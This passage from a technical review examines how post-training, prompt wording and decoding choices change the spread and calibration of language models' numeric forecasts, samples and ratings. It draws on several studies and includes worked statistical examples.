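That ranking includes only assistants, so it cannot show what post-training changed. To test this, Merrill and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1 with 70 and 405 billion parameters. They used 100 new simulated epidemics and 100 series that grew linearly without a crash. For each series, every model received the same 60 past values as raw numbers, with no instructions, and generated ten continuations at a temperature of 0.8. The researchers calculated CRPS from these continuations.

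The table shows the epidemic results. The share is the proportion of series on which the tuned model's CRPS was at least ten times the base model's.

| Steps ahead | 70B median CRPS, base and tuned | 70B share | 405B median CRPS, base and tuned | 405B share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,300 and 1,000 | 0% | 1,500 and 1,500 | 0% |
| 90 | 270 and 310 | 27% | 550 and 9,400 | 51% |
| 210 | 190 and 230 | 41% | 680 and 23,000 | 63% |

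Post-training hardly changed the 70B model's median error but made many of its forecasts far worse. In the 405B model, the typical forecast also became much worse. On the straight-line series, no error grew tenfold at 90 or 210 steps. At the longest horizon, after trimming extreme values, post-training increased the 70B model's average error on those series by about 20% and left the 405B model's unchanged. If tuned models simply handled bare numbers badly, their straight-line forecasts should have suffered more too.

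Some of the errors are extremely large. For the tuned 405B model at 210 steps, the trimmed average was 3.6 × 10¹⁶, although no simulated population exceeded a million people. Exponential extrapolation can produce such figures. For example, a series that starts at 100 and grows by 10% per step passes 49 billion after 210 steps.

CRPS measures error, so these results do not show whether post-training narrowed or widened the forecasts. If the outcome is 100, a model that always predicts 10,000 has a CRPS of 9,900, and so does a forecast split evenly between 100 and 39,700, although only the second has any spread. Publishing the SD of the ten continuations alongside the CRPS would show which happened.

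Narrowing could be part of the cause. A tuned model that nearly always writes the most probable next number may continue the growth without interruption, while a base model's more random choices sometimes interrupt it. If this conjecture is right, a loss of spread at each token could lead to more extreme forecasts 210 steps later.

Merrill and colleagues warn that their comparison cannot separate the effects of RLHF from those of instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on formats, because Meta has not released the intermediate checkpoints. They also warn that the result may not hold when a user asks for quantiles. The comparison is still good evidence that post-training can make numeric forecasts worse without pulling them towards a cautious middle value.

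### Justified caution in yes-or-no forecasts

When the evidence is weak, a probability near 50% is the correct forecast for a yes-or-no event, although models that stay near 50% often look underconfident. The calibration slope distinguishes underconfidence from a correct response to weak evidence.

In the constructed example below, a model gives half the events a probability of 70% and the other half 30%. Only the outcomes differ between rows. The last column shows the effect of moving the forecasts away from 50%, to 81% and 19%.

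| Share of the 70% group that happens | Share of the 30% group that happens | Calibration slope | Brier score | Brier score after moving outward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 0.210 | 0.223 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.285 |

Moving the forecasts outward helps only in the first row, where they were too compressed. In the second row the forecasts were justifiably cautious, and in the third they were already overconfident.

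### Hedging towards 50%

The suspicion that tuning makes forecasts overly cautious is several years old. In *are language models good at making predictions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter gwern noted that GPT-4's forecasts in one study peaked at about 60% and looked as if someone had tuned them to be "mealy-mouthed". gwern based this impression on a graph and had no base model for comparison.

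Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) claim in *AIA Forecaster* that language models in general tend to give about 60% when the true probability is 85%, and 95% when the outcome is certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. In their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, ten agents search the news and forecast the same event. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements and can revise the average forecast.

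The second habit may be sensible. If events of a certain kind happen 97% of the time, a forecast of 95% has an expected Brier score of 0.0295, slightly better than the 0.0300 for a forecast of 100%. To tell whether an answer is too cautious, a forecaster needs outcomes from many similar forecasts, not just the reasoning behind that answer.

To correct the hedging, Alur and colleagues multiply the log-odds of each forecast by a constant:

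log(new p / (1 − new p)) = d × log(p / (1 − p))

This is called extremising when d is above 1, and they show that it is equivalent to a form of Platt scaling, a standard method for recalibrating probabilities. A fitted d works like a calibration slope on the log-odds scale, so a value above 1 means the forecasts were too close to 50%. They set d to √3 (about 1.73), following earlier research on combining forecasts. This changes 60% to 67%, 80% to 92% and 95% to 99.4%.

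On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, the Brier score improved from 0.1140 without a correction to 0.1076 with it. Part of this gain may come from the supervisor, because 0.1140 is also the score for a plain average of ten forecasts and 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system. The supervisor alone brought the score to 0.1125. Fitting the correction to a different set of questions gave 0.1104, so the benefit does not depend on choosing d to suit this test.

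These forecasts were therefore too compressed. Alur and colleagues consider RLHF the likely cause, but their results for people suggest another cause. The best value of d was 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster and 1.72 for a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The superforecasters' combined forecasts were also too close to 50%, even though people don't undergo RLHF.

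Averaging can explain this. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone with both pieces should say about 84%, but the two forecasts average 70%. The superforecasters' figure was the median of about eight forecasts per question, and the AIA Forecaster combines ten runs that may have found different articles. Only the difference between 2.27 and 1.72 could reflect a tendency specific to language models, and even that could come from how the runs differ.

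### Tests on newer models

Extremising does not always help. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with news access on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. Platt scaling, the same kind of correction as before, made the forecaster's Brier score 1.7% worse, while James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards a common value, improved it by 0.9%.

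The uncorrected forecasts in this test appear to be single runs, since averaging ten runs was a separate method that improved the score by 6.6%. This may explain why the two studies' results differ, because averaging removes random variation between runs and so raises the calibration slope. The same model's forecasts could therefore seem too extreme in single runs and too moderate when averaged, although the studies also used different questions and forecasting systems.

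Recalibration also produced large gains in other tests, but those tests do not show that the problem was hedging. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 0.157 to 0.139 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and from 0.158 to 0.142 for Qwen3-32B. Platt scaling did not change how well the forecasts ranked events by likelihood, so the gains came entirely from adjusting the probability scale.

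Accuracy also rose, from 79.9% to 82.7% for Claude. Extremising alone never moves a forecast across 50%, so if accuracy means being on the right side of 50%, the fitted correction must also have shifted the forecasts up or down. At least some of the original error therefore came from forecasts that were too high or too low overall, as when a model expects too many events to happen.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found even larger gains on questions about scientific evidence. Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four models not specially trained for the task by 0.077 to 0.102. Claude Opus 5, presumably one of the four, scored 0.200 afterwards, so it must have scored at least 0.277 before. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and well-calibrated forecasts moved only part of the way towards 50% would never score worse than that. Opus 5's original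 forecasts must therefore have been overconfident or systematically too high or too low.

Whether forecasts hedge seems to depend on the system and the questions. None of these recalibration results shows what post-training did, because they do not identify the stage of training at which the errors arose. A direct test would give a base model and its tuned version the same questions, all published after their training data ended, with worked examples in the prompt. If post-training causes hedging, the tuned model should have a higher calibration slope, in single runs as well as in averages.

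Post-training can also improve probability forecasts when it rewards accuracy. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes a model trained with several rewards that are highest, on average, for honest probabilities. On 965 new questions, every trained version had a lower Brier score and a lower calibration error than the original model.

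## How the wording of the request changes the spread

Changing the request alone can alter the spread of a single model's answers, sometimes by more than post-training does.

### Ten requests for the same distributions

Jang and colleagues tested ten wordings of a request to GPT-4o, using the five target distributions, such as a fair coin, from their comparison of base and tuned models. With eight of the wordings, they asked for one answer per call and made 200 calls for each target. With the other two, they asked for the whole distribution in one reply. The table gives the mean total variation distance from the targets.

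| Request | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| One answer, plain request | 0.52 |
| One answer, after a report of how the model's past answers missed the target | 0.47 |
| One answer, after an apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| One answer, with the report worded as if about another assistant | 0.50 |
| One answer, with an instruction to counteract mode collapse | 0.52 |
| One answer, after 20 examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
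| One answer, after silently imagining a random draw | 0.43 |
| One answer, using a written procedure for random sampling | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| A probability for each option | 0.03 |

A model that always gave the most probable option would score 0.54, so none of the requests for single answers helped much. Telling GPT-4o to counteract mode collapse reduced its distance from the 70–30 target from 0.30 to 0.125, but increased its distance from three other targets. For one of these, which put 40% on each end of a five-point scale, the distance rose from 0.60 to 0.78 because most of the answers fell on the three middle options. The model apparently avoided the obvious answers without giving the others in the right proportions.

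The sampling procedure failed for another reason. The model is supposed to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to look up the answer. For five equally likely options, a number below 0.2 means 1, a number between 0.2 and 0.4 means 2, and so on. But the random decimals GPT-4o picked in an earlier test all fell between 0.27 and 0.76. A model that picks only from that range never answers 1 or 5, so its distance from the target is at least 0.4. The measured distance was 0.70.

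### Why describing is easier than drawing

A model asked to sample from a 70–30 split has to give the two answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, because the decoding software uses those probabilities to choose between them. If the request is to describe the split instead, the model can put all its probability on the single reply "0.70 and 0.30". Training that concentrates a model on its best reply therefore distorts the samples without harming the description, provided the best reply is accurate.

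Asking for a list also helps because the model can balance each new answer against the ones it has already written, which it can't do across separate calls.

Neither of the two successful requests made GPT-4o a better source of random answers. When it wrote down probabilities, the researchers' software made the 200 draws. The remaining distance of 0.03 is no more than sampling error, which would average about 0.04 for a perfect sampler on these targets. Its lists were too even to be random and were in effect descriptions of the distribution, written out as examples. Across ten lists of 20, GPT-4o gave each number from 1 to 5 exactly 40 times, which independent draws would do about once in 30,000 attempts.

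Post-training seems to leave this ability intact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean distance on lists was 0.08 for the base model and 0.06 for the tuned one, although tuning raised the distance on separate draws from 0.19 to 0.34.

### When the prompt does not state the target

In all these tests the prompt contained the right proportions, so success doesn't show that the model could supply proportions of its own.

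Jang and colleagues compared two ways of asking GPT-4o to predict Americans' answers to 100 Pew Research Center survey questions, each on a five-point scale. In the usual silicon-sampling method, GPT-4o answered each question once as each of 100 personas, defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The mean distance between the pooled answers and the real ones was 0.46. It was 0.22 when GPT-4o instead estimated the whole population's answers in one call, without personas.

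The personas' answers hardly varied. The researchers ran 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, and 57 combinations produced the same answer every time. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not help (the distance was 0.48), so a poor choice of personas does not explain the error.

The fall from 0.46 to 0.22 is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, because almost any spread-out answer is closer to the human distribution than a collapsed one. Suppose 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15% of people choose the five options. Always giving the most popular answer puts a model at a distance of 0.70 from that distribution, while giving each option 20%, which requires no knowledge of the question, reduces the distance to 0.15.

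The same problem affects one of the researchers' checks. On the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions were still closer to the real answers than the personas were (0.34 against 0.49). This helps someone choose between the two methods, but an uninformed even split might also have been closer than the personas. A test of knowledge would compare the descriptions with a fixed guess, such as the average distribution over all the other questions.

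Other work also suggests that models describe distributions better than they sample from them, even when the prompt doesn't give the target distribution. *String Seed of Thought* (2025), which proposes another prompting method, cites a study of both known and unknown distributions, which found that models inferred the probabilities more accurately than they sampled from them. Even so, a model may describe American opinion well because its training data includes published polls. Jang and colleagues warn that descriptions may be less accurate for populations that the training data covers poorly, and that nobody can check them in advance without real answers.

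A description of the population also contains no individual respondents, so it can't show how one person's answers to different questions are related. Many users of simulated surveys need to know this.

### Verbalized Sampling

Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose as a remedy for typicality bias, draws single answers from a distribution that the model describes. The prompt asks for several possible responses, usually five, each with a numeric probability. It tells the model to sample them from the full distribution or, for more variety, only from responses with a probability below 0.10. Software then picks one response, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities. If the user needs many answers, the software can keep all the responses and repeat the call.

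The argument for the method is that a collapsed model gives its most probable reply to any request, so the request should be one whose most probable reply contains variety. A request for one joke produces the most typical joke, and a request for five produces a list. Zhang and colleagues expect a request for jokes with their probabilities to produce something close to the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

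They tested the method on three tasks relevant to numeric predictions or to the spread of answers:

- **Die rolls.** Each model produced 600 rolls of a fair die, and the researchers measured the KL divergence from an even distribution.
- **Short questions.** Models gave 100 answers to each of 40 questions such as "Name a US state". The researchers compared the answers with how often each one occurs in a large collection of web text.
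- **Donations.** Models played people whom a persuader asks to give money to a charity, and the researchers compared the amounts with those that real people gave in 200 dialogues.

The table gives averages over the models tested. For the donations, the distribution gap is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real amounts.

| Measure | One answer per call | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
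|---|---|---|---|
| Die rolls, KL divergence | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| Short questions, KL divergence | 14.43 | 4.27 | 3.50 |
| Short questions, share of valid answers covered | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Donations, distribution gap | 0.390 | 0.287 | 0.198 or 0.246 |
| Donations, error per dialogue | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.625 or 0.628 |

Asking for a plain list achieved 97% of the improvement on die rolls and 93% on the short questions, so most of the benefit came from asking for several answers at once. Asking for one roll at a time also reduced the divergence, to 0.119, as long as the requests were in the same conversation and the earlier rolls stayed in view.

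Nearly equal totals for each number can also make the rolls look more random than they are, as happened with West and Potts's lists of ten integers. A model that avoids repeats within each list produces nearly equal totals, but five rolls of a real die are all different only 9% of the time.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found Verbalized Sampling about as good as a plain request for all the answers, if not worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, and the instructions in the user's message, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with Verbalized Sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

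Verbalized Sampling added more on the donation task, but the probabilities may not be the reason. The gap of 0.198 comes from a version in which the model set the number of responses and the software picked one at random, ignoring the probabilities. The version that used the probabilities, with five responses each time, had a gap of 0.246. The two versions also differ in the number of responses, so the comparison doesn't prove that the probabilities are useless.

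The distribution gap fell by about half in the better version, while the average error per dialogue fell by only 4%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gap fell from 0.514 to 0.291, but the error rose from 0.660 to 0.667. The simulated amounts looked much more like the real ones as a group, but the models were hardly any better at predicting how much each person would give. That is acceptable in a simulation, where the group matters, but Verbalized Sampling would do little for someone who wants individual predictions.

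### Shuffling the options and the question

For simulations that need a separate answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues propose Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, named after the lead researcher of an early study that used personas. Each call randomly combines one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the persona description, giving 36 possible versions of the prompt. The number of calls stays the same, so there is no extra cost.

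The table shows the mean distance from the real answers on the 100 opinion questions.

| Model | Personas, fixed prompt | Personas, shuffled prompt | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (tuned) | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (tuned) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Shuffling reduced the distance by 21% for GPT-4o and by about 35% for the smaller models. As the researchers acknowledge, this alone does not show that the added variation is realistic. In the constructed example above, a model that always gives the fourth option, which 25% of people choose, has a distance of 0.75. If it instead answers completely at random in 30% of calls, its distance falls to 0.51, so noise alone reduces the distance by 32%.

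The researchers therefore looked for signs that the new variation had some structure. Changing only the spaces, punctuation and opening words of the prompt had almost no effect on the spread or the distance, so varying the prompt without changing its content is not enough. But content can increase variety even when it is unrelated to the question. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) reports more distinct answers after a random word or sentence was placed before the prompt. That variety is welcome when the request is to name a city, for example, but in a survey a random word gives the model no information about the respondent, so the added variety could well be noise.

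Differences between political parties are a better test. On 50 questions, Jang and colleagues compared the gap between Democratic and Republican personas with the gap between real Democrats and Republicans. With shuffling, the correlation between the simulated and real gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the simulated gap had the right direction on 38 questions (76%) instead of 32 (64%). Noise that affected every persona alike would probably not cause this improvement. However, the improvement is modest, since it amounts to six more questions with the right direction.

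Another of their tests is less convincing. For two Qwen models, the shuffled answers moved towards the distribution that the same model gave when asked to describe the population, and ended up closer to it than to an even split. Pure noise can produce the same result. In the constructed example, the model that answers at random in 30% of calls ends up 0.51 from the real distribution and 0.56 from an even split, although all the variation it gained was spread evenly across the answers.

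Shuffling may improve the party gaps by revealing small differences that a fixed prompt hides. Suppose a Democratic persona leans towards 3.6 on a five-point scale and a Republican one towards 4.4, and the model rounds both to 4. If different wordings shift each value by −0.5, 0 or +0.5 before rounding, the Democratic answers become 3, 4 and 4, and the Republican answers 4, 4 and 5. The averages are 3.67 and 4.33, a gap of about 0.67, which is close to the original 0.8. This is a conjecture, and the researchers leave open why a new order or phrasing changes the answer at all.

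If this is right, shuffling recovers some real differences between groups, but the spread within each group comes from the choice of wordings. That spread doesn't depend on how much people who fit the same persona disagree, so a different set of wordings could make it larger or smaller.

### Changing the range of a rating scale

The range of a rating scale also affects how the scores cluster. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, their comparison of base and tuned judges, Sato and colleagues had four tuned models rate the same English grammar corrections from 1 to 5, from 0 to 9 and from 1 to 100. The table gives the excess kurtosis of the scores and their correlation with human scores.

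| Model | Kurtosis: 1–5 | Kurtosis: 0–9 | Kurtosis: 1–100 | Correlation: 1–5 | Correlation: 0–9 | Correlation: 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −0.58 | 1.03 | 5.38 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | 1.95 | 8.49 | 12.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama | 0.73 | 3.51 | 2.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Qwen | 2.13 | 2.20 | 4.63 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Kurtosis was lowest on the scale from 1 to 5 for every model, but the most accurate scale differed between models. Mistral was equally accurate on the scales with the lowest and highest kurtosis, and Qwen was most accurate on the one in between, so low kurtosis is a poor guide to which scale to use.

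For Llama, changing the scale undid some of the apparent harm from tuning. On the 0–9 scale, its correlation fell from 0.32 before tuning to 0.18 after. Asking the tuned model for scores from 1 to 5 raised the correlation to 0.25, which recovered half of the loss. The base model's correlation might also have been different on the shorter scale, so the true loss from tuning is uncertain.

The gains were smaller for translations from English to German, where clustering was worst. Changing the scale from 0–9 to 1–5 cut Gemma's kurtosis from 128 to 72 and Mistral's from 53 to 12. Changing it from 0–9 to 1–100 raised Gemma's correlation from 0.08 to 0.14, which is still very low, and changed the other models' correlations by no more than 0.02.

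Sato and colleagues conclude that changing the range is the most promising remedy they tried, but they call it a heuristic that depends on the task. A user needs some human scores to find the best range, and measuring accuracy on the same texts used to choose the range would exaggerate the gain.

### Identical answers on thirteen scales

Changing the rating scale can also move the scores up or down. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer questions from six benchmarks and then rate its own answers on thirteen numeric scales, keeping the answers and criteria the same each time. They converted all the ratings to a 0 to 100 range, so a perfectly consistent judge would give each answer the same converted score on every scale.

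On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, the average rating, converted to a 0–100 range, was 97.4 with a scale from 0 to 5 and 88.3 with a scale from 0.3 to 0.7. Across the twelve other scales, 14.2% of individual ratings differed by more than 10 points from the rating on the 0–5 scale. Rounding may explain some of these differences. If the judge uses only whole numbers on the 0–5 scale, neighbouring scores are 20 points apart, so an answer worth 87 has to get 80 or 100. Scoring the answers twice on the same scale would show how much the ratings vary when the scale stays the same.

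Rounding cannot explain how much ratings shifted on some unusual scales. More than 81% of ratings on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 differed by over 10 points from those on a scale from 0 to 100, as did 59% on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7. Only 14% of ratings shifted that much on a scale from 1 to 2, which is just as wide, so the width of the scales does not explain the shifts.

The cause appears to be a preference for particular numbers. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to 80 out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, it gave the maximum, 5, in 78.9% of cases, which converts to 100. The model probably rated the answers as equally good both times, but its preferred high number, 7.0, is below the top of the 6.2–7.2 scale. The preference had little effect on a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, because the preferred score of 2.0 is close to the maximum and converts to 95.

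The scale also changed how concentrated the ratings were. On the scale from 3.7 to 4.7, the most common score was 4.6, with only 32.9% of the ratings. Clustering, measured by the largest share, would therefore look severe on the 0–5 scale and much weaker on this one, though the model and the answers were the same. The lower share is not evidence of better judgement, because the model may have divided its top ratings between 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. The clustering on the 0–5 scale may also be justified, since many of the answers may have deserved full marks.

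Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer removed much of the inconsistency between scales. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of mathematics ratings that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because it is less clear which open-ended answers deserve the maximum.

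The size of the effect depends on the model. Kim and colleagues also compared judges' ratings on the 0–5 scale with their ratings on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. The share of ratings that moved by more than 10 points ranged from 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-3-4B the share was 88%, but the model still had an 87.5% chance of scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one. All the judges were tuned models, so the study doesn't show whether base models give the same numbers unusually often.

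### Is collapse a fixed property of a tuned model?

Wording cannot account for the whole difference between base and tuned models, because Ansari kept the prompt fixed and all 15 tuned models still gave less even random numbers than their base models. But the amount of collapse measured also depends on the request. On the five stated targets, the largest difference between a base model and its tuned version was 0.34, for Qwen2.5-7B. Asking GPT-4o for a description instead of a draw made a difference of 0.49.

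Changing the wording of a request can recover some of the variety that tuning seems to remove. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from the Tülu 3 models. After preference tuning, a direct request retained 24% of the base model's diversity, and Verbalized Sampling retained 67%. These figures measure diversity in the meaning of texts, but they are consistent with the results of the numeric tests.

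Rewording the request has done less to improve predictions of individual cases. It roughly halved the gap between simulated and real donations but hardly changed the error for each person. Changing the rating scale moved most correlations with human scores by a few hundredths. If a tuned model cannot distinguish between two patients or two essays, a better request may spread out its scores without making them more accurate.

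A claim that a model has collapsed is incomplete without the request that produced the result, because the wording can change the spread. Merrill and colleagues' forecasts, for example, depended on whether the prompt named the subject of the numbers. Still, none of the eight wordings that Jang and colleagues tried worked well for getting GPT-4o to make independent random choices in separate calls. A user who needs such choices would do better to ask for the probabilities and draw from them with other software.

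## Correcting the spread by decoding, rescaling or retraining

Without changing the prompt, a user can change how software turns the model's probabilities into a number, adjust the resulting numbers, or train the model further. These corrections affect different kinds of spread, so one that improves a simulated survey may make a set of forecasts worse.

### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature requires no retraining and increases the spread of a model's predictions for the same prompt. Sato and colleagues tried it in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, but found changing the range of the rating scale more promising.

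A higher temperature does little when one answer holds nearly all the probability, as with GPT-4o's answers to the 70–30 request. Suppose a model gives an essay a 7 with a probability of 99.99% and an 8 with a probability of 0.01%. Even at a temperature of 5, it still answers 7 in 86% of draws. The same temperature turns a 60–40 split for another essay into 52–48, which removes most of the difference between the two probabilities, so no single setting suits both essays. Temperature also never changes which answer is most probable, so it can't move a peak that is in the wrong place.

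Raising the sampling temperature has a hard-to-predict effect on the spread across cases. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, two essays have a 1% and a 10% chance of scoring 8 and otherwise score 7. Their average scores over many draws differ by 0.09. The difference grows to 0.16 at a temperature of 2 but shrinks to 0.06 at 10. Single draws become noisier as the temperature rises.

West and Potts found that high temperatures also produce text that isn't a number. Ansari recommends computing the probabilities of only the valid answers, scaling them to add up to 1, and sampling from the result. This removes the invalid text but keeps the relative probabilities of the valid answers, so a model that answers 17 almost every time will still do so. For closed models, whose probabilities users can't fully inspect, Ansari recommends drawing the random number with other software and passing it to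 the model.

### Averaging the score probabilities

Software can also read the model's probability for every score and report the average score, weighted by probability, instead of the most probable one. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, a model gives one essay a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4. It gives another essay a 3 with probability 0.55 and a 2 with probability 0.45. The most probable score is 3 for both essays, but the averages are 3.4 and 2.55.

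Taking the probability-weighted average of the possible scores eliminates spread across repeated runs of the same prompt, because the same probabilities always give the same average. The average usually reveals differences between cases that the most probable score hides, but it can also shrink differences that greedy decoding had exaggerated.

Averaging many draws would approach the same result, but slowly if the distribution has nearly collapsed. If a 4 has a probability of 1%, ten draws will contain no 4 about 90% of the time, whereas the probabilities show it immediately.

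The average also suits the usual measures of accuracy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, prove that the prediction with the lowest squared error also has the highest possible correlation with the truth. The reason is that, for any prediction P based on the available inputs,

correlation(P, Y) = correlation(P, m) × SD(m) / SD(Y)

where m is the average outcome among cases with the same inputs. Nothing about P affects the second factor, and the first is highest when P equals m or a stretched or shifted version of it. The proof concerns the true average outcome, though, and the average of a model's probabilities may be far from that if the probabilities are wrong.

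Tests have mostly favoured averaging. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Michal Lukasik and colleagues in which averaging beat both greedy decoding and a vote among several sampled answers on text similarity and sentiment. Zhang and colleagues report that their own tests confirmed the finding of two 2025 studies, one by Lukasik's group and one by Cheng-Han Chiang and colleagues, that averaging gives higher correlations with no extra training.

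When the scale uses single digits, the model gives the probability of every answer in one step. For longer numbers, software must score many candidates or draw many samples, so Su and Lease rate the method's running cost as high. Closed models may also provide only a few of the probabilities, which is why *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used only the five most probable tokens. If a model reasons before it answers, the average changes with the reasoning, so some spread remains between runs of the same prompt.

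### Dividing out a model's favourite numbers

If a model gives certain numbers too often whatever the text, software can try to measure that preference and remove it. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured it by asking for random integers from the rating scale in ten different wordings and averaging the probabilities. They then corrected the probability of each score y:

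corrected(y) ∝ original(y) / random(y)^λ

where random(y) is the probability of y in the random-number test and λ sets the strength of the correction. The final score is the average of the corrected probabilities.

Suppose that in the random-number test the model gives 3 with probability 0.6 and 1, 2, 4 and 5 with probability 0.1 each. With λ = 1, the correction moves the average ratings for the two essays above from 3.4 and 2.55 to 3.8 and 2.17, which nearly doubles the difference between them. The extra spread is an improvement only if the preference for 3 distorted the original ratings.

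Asato and colleagues tested five tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table averages results across the models for the version that worked best overall, which put the random-number request after the instructions for the rating task. The "blank text" columns show an older method, which divides the model's probabilities by those it gives when a placeholder such as "N/A" replaces the text.

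| Task | Rank correlation: uncorrected | Rank correlation: blank text | Rank correlation: random numbers | Squared error: uncorrected | Squared error: blank text | Squared error: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.75 | 1.87 | 1.69 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 2.15 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| Similarity of sentences | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 3.01 | 1.49 | 1.57 |
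| Relatedness of sentences | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 2.86 | 0.97 | 1.21 |

Both corrections helped on most tasks, and neither was consistently better. Much of the average gain came from a few weak judges. On sentence similarity, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.07 to 0.47, while the average for the other four models rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. On relatedness, Llama and Gemma accounted for the entire gain.

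Asato and colleagues also reweighted the scores to match a smooth curve fitted to the human scores, as Sato and colleagues had done. This slightly lowered the average correlation on all four tasks but reduced the squared error on three.

The main weakness of random-number requests is that a model's bias when picking random numbers can differ from its bias when giving ratings. In the helpfulness results, four of the five models gave most replies a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, although 4 was the most common human score. The models had no such bias towards 3 in the random-number test, so the correction made 3 even more probable. Asato and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability, but the test had also measured the wrong bias.

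Choosing λ is difficult too. The researchers tuned it on 208 to 1,500 labelled examples per task. When they allowed values up to 10 instead of 1, the average correlation on summaries fell from 0.38 to 0.31, because the value that worked best on the labelled examples worked less well on new ones. A user with that many labelled examples could fit a calibration line instead.

### Rescaling to a known mean and spread

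Linear rescaling needs only the finished predictions and the mean and SD of the true values:

new prediction = outcome mean + (prediction − prediction mean) × SD(Y) / SD(P)

Linear rescaling with a positive slope changes the predictions' spread across cases and their overall level, but not the order of the cases or the correlation with the truth. If the predictions are repeated draws, it multiplies their spread within each prompt by the same factor.

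Rescaling helps when the number of cases above a cut-off matters and the cut-off must stay fixed, for example because other clinics use the published one.

For individual accuracy, rescaling to the full SD usually goes too far. When the predictions have the right mean, their error is

mean squared error = SD(P)² − 2r × SD(P) × SD(Y) + SD(Y)²

In the earlier example, where r is 0.6 and the outcome SD is 10, full rescaling always gives an error of 80, compared with 64 for well-calibrated predictions and 73 for predictions with half the right SD. Full rescaling reduces the error of compressed predictions only if their SD was below (2r − 1) × SD(Y), which is 2 in this example. If r is 0.5 or less, changing the spread in this way never reduces the error, and if r is below 0.5, the rescaled predictions are worse than predicting the average for everyone.

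Kaliosis and colleagues rescaled the models' estimates in their PTSD study. Without examples in the prompt, rescaling reduced the average absolute error of the tuned Llama-3.1-70B model from 10.95 to 8.25 points. The error of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, hardly changed (8.81 to 8.85), and GPT-5's rose from 7.89 to 8.49. All the correlations after rescaling in the study's main results were below 0.5, so by squared error all these rescaled estimates would be less accurate than giving every patient the average score.

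Rescaling can lower a model's average error even when its estimates barely distinguish between patients. It cut the base Llama model's error from 31.79 to 9.42, not far above the tuned model's 8.25, but the model's estimates still correlated with the patients' scores at only 0.19.

Rescaling slightly changed the correlations in the study, from 0.426 to 0.434 for the tuned Llama model. A purely linear correction cannot change a correlation, so the difference probably comes from the square-root transformation that the procedure also included. Kaliosis and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable when the distribution of true scores is unknown.

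A user who wants accurate predictions can multiply by the calibration slope instead of by SD(Y) / SD(P). In the example, multiplying predictions with an SD of 3 by the slope of 2 restores the ideal SD of 6. Estimating the slope requires cases with both a prediction and a true value. With 100 such cases, the slope's standard error in this example would be about 0.27. Extremising does much the same for probability forecasts as multiplying by the slope does for numeric predictions.

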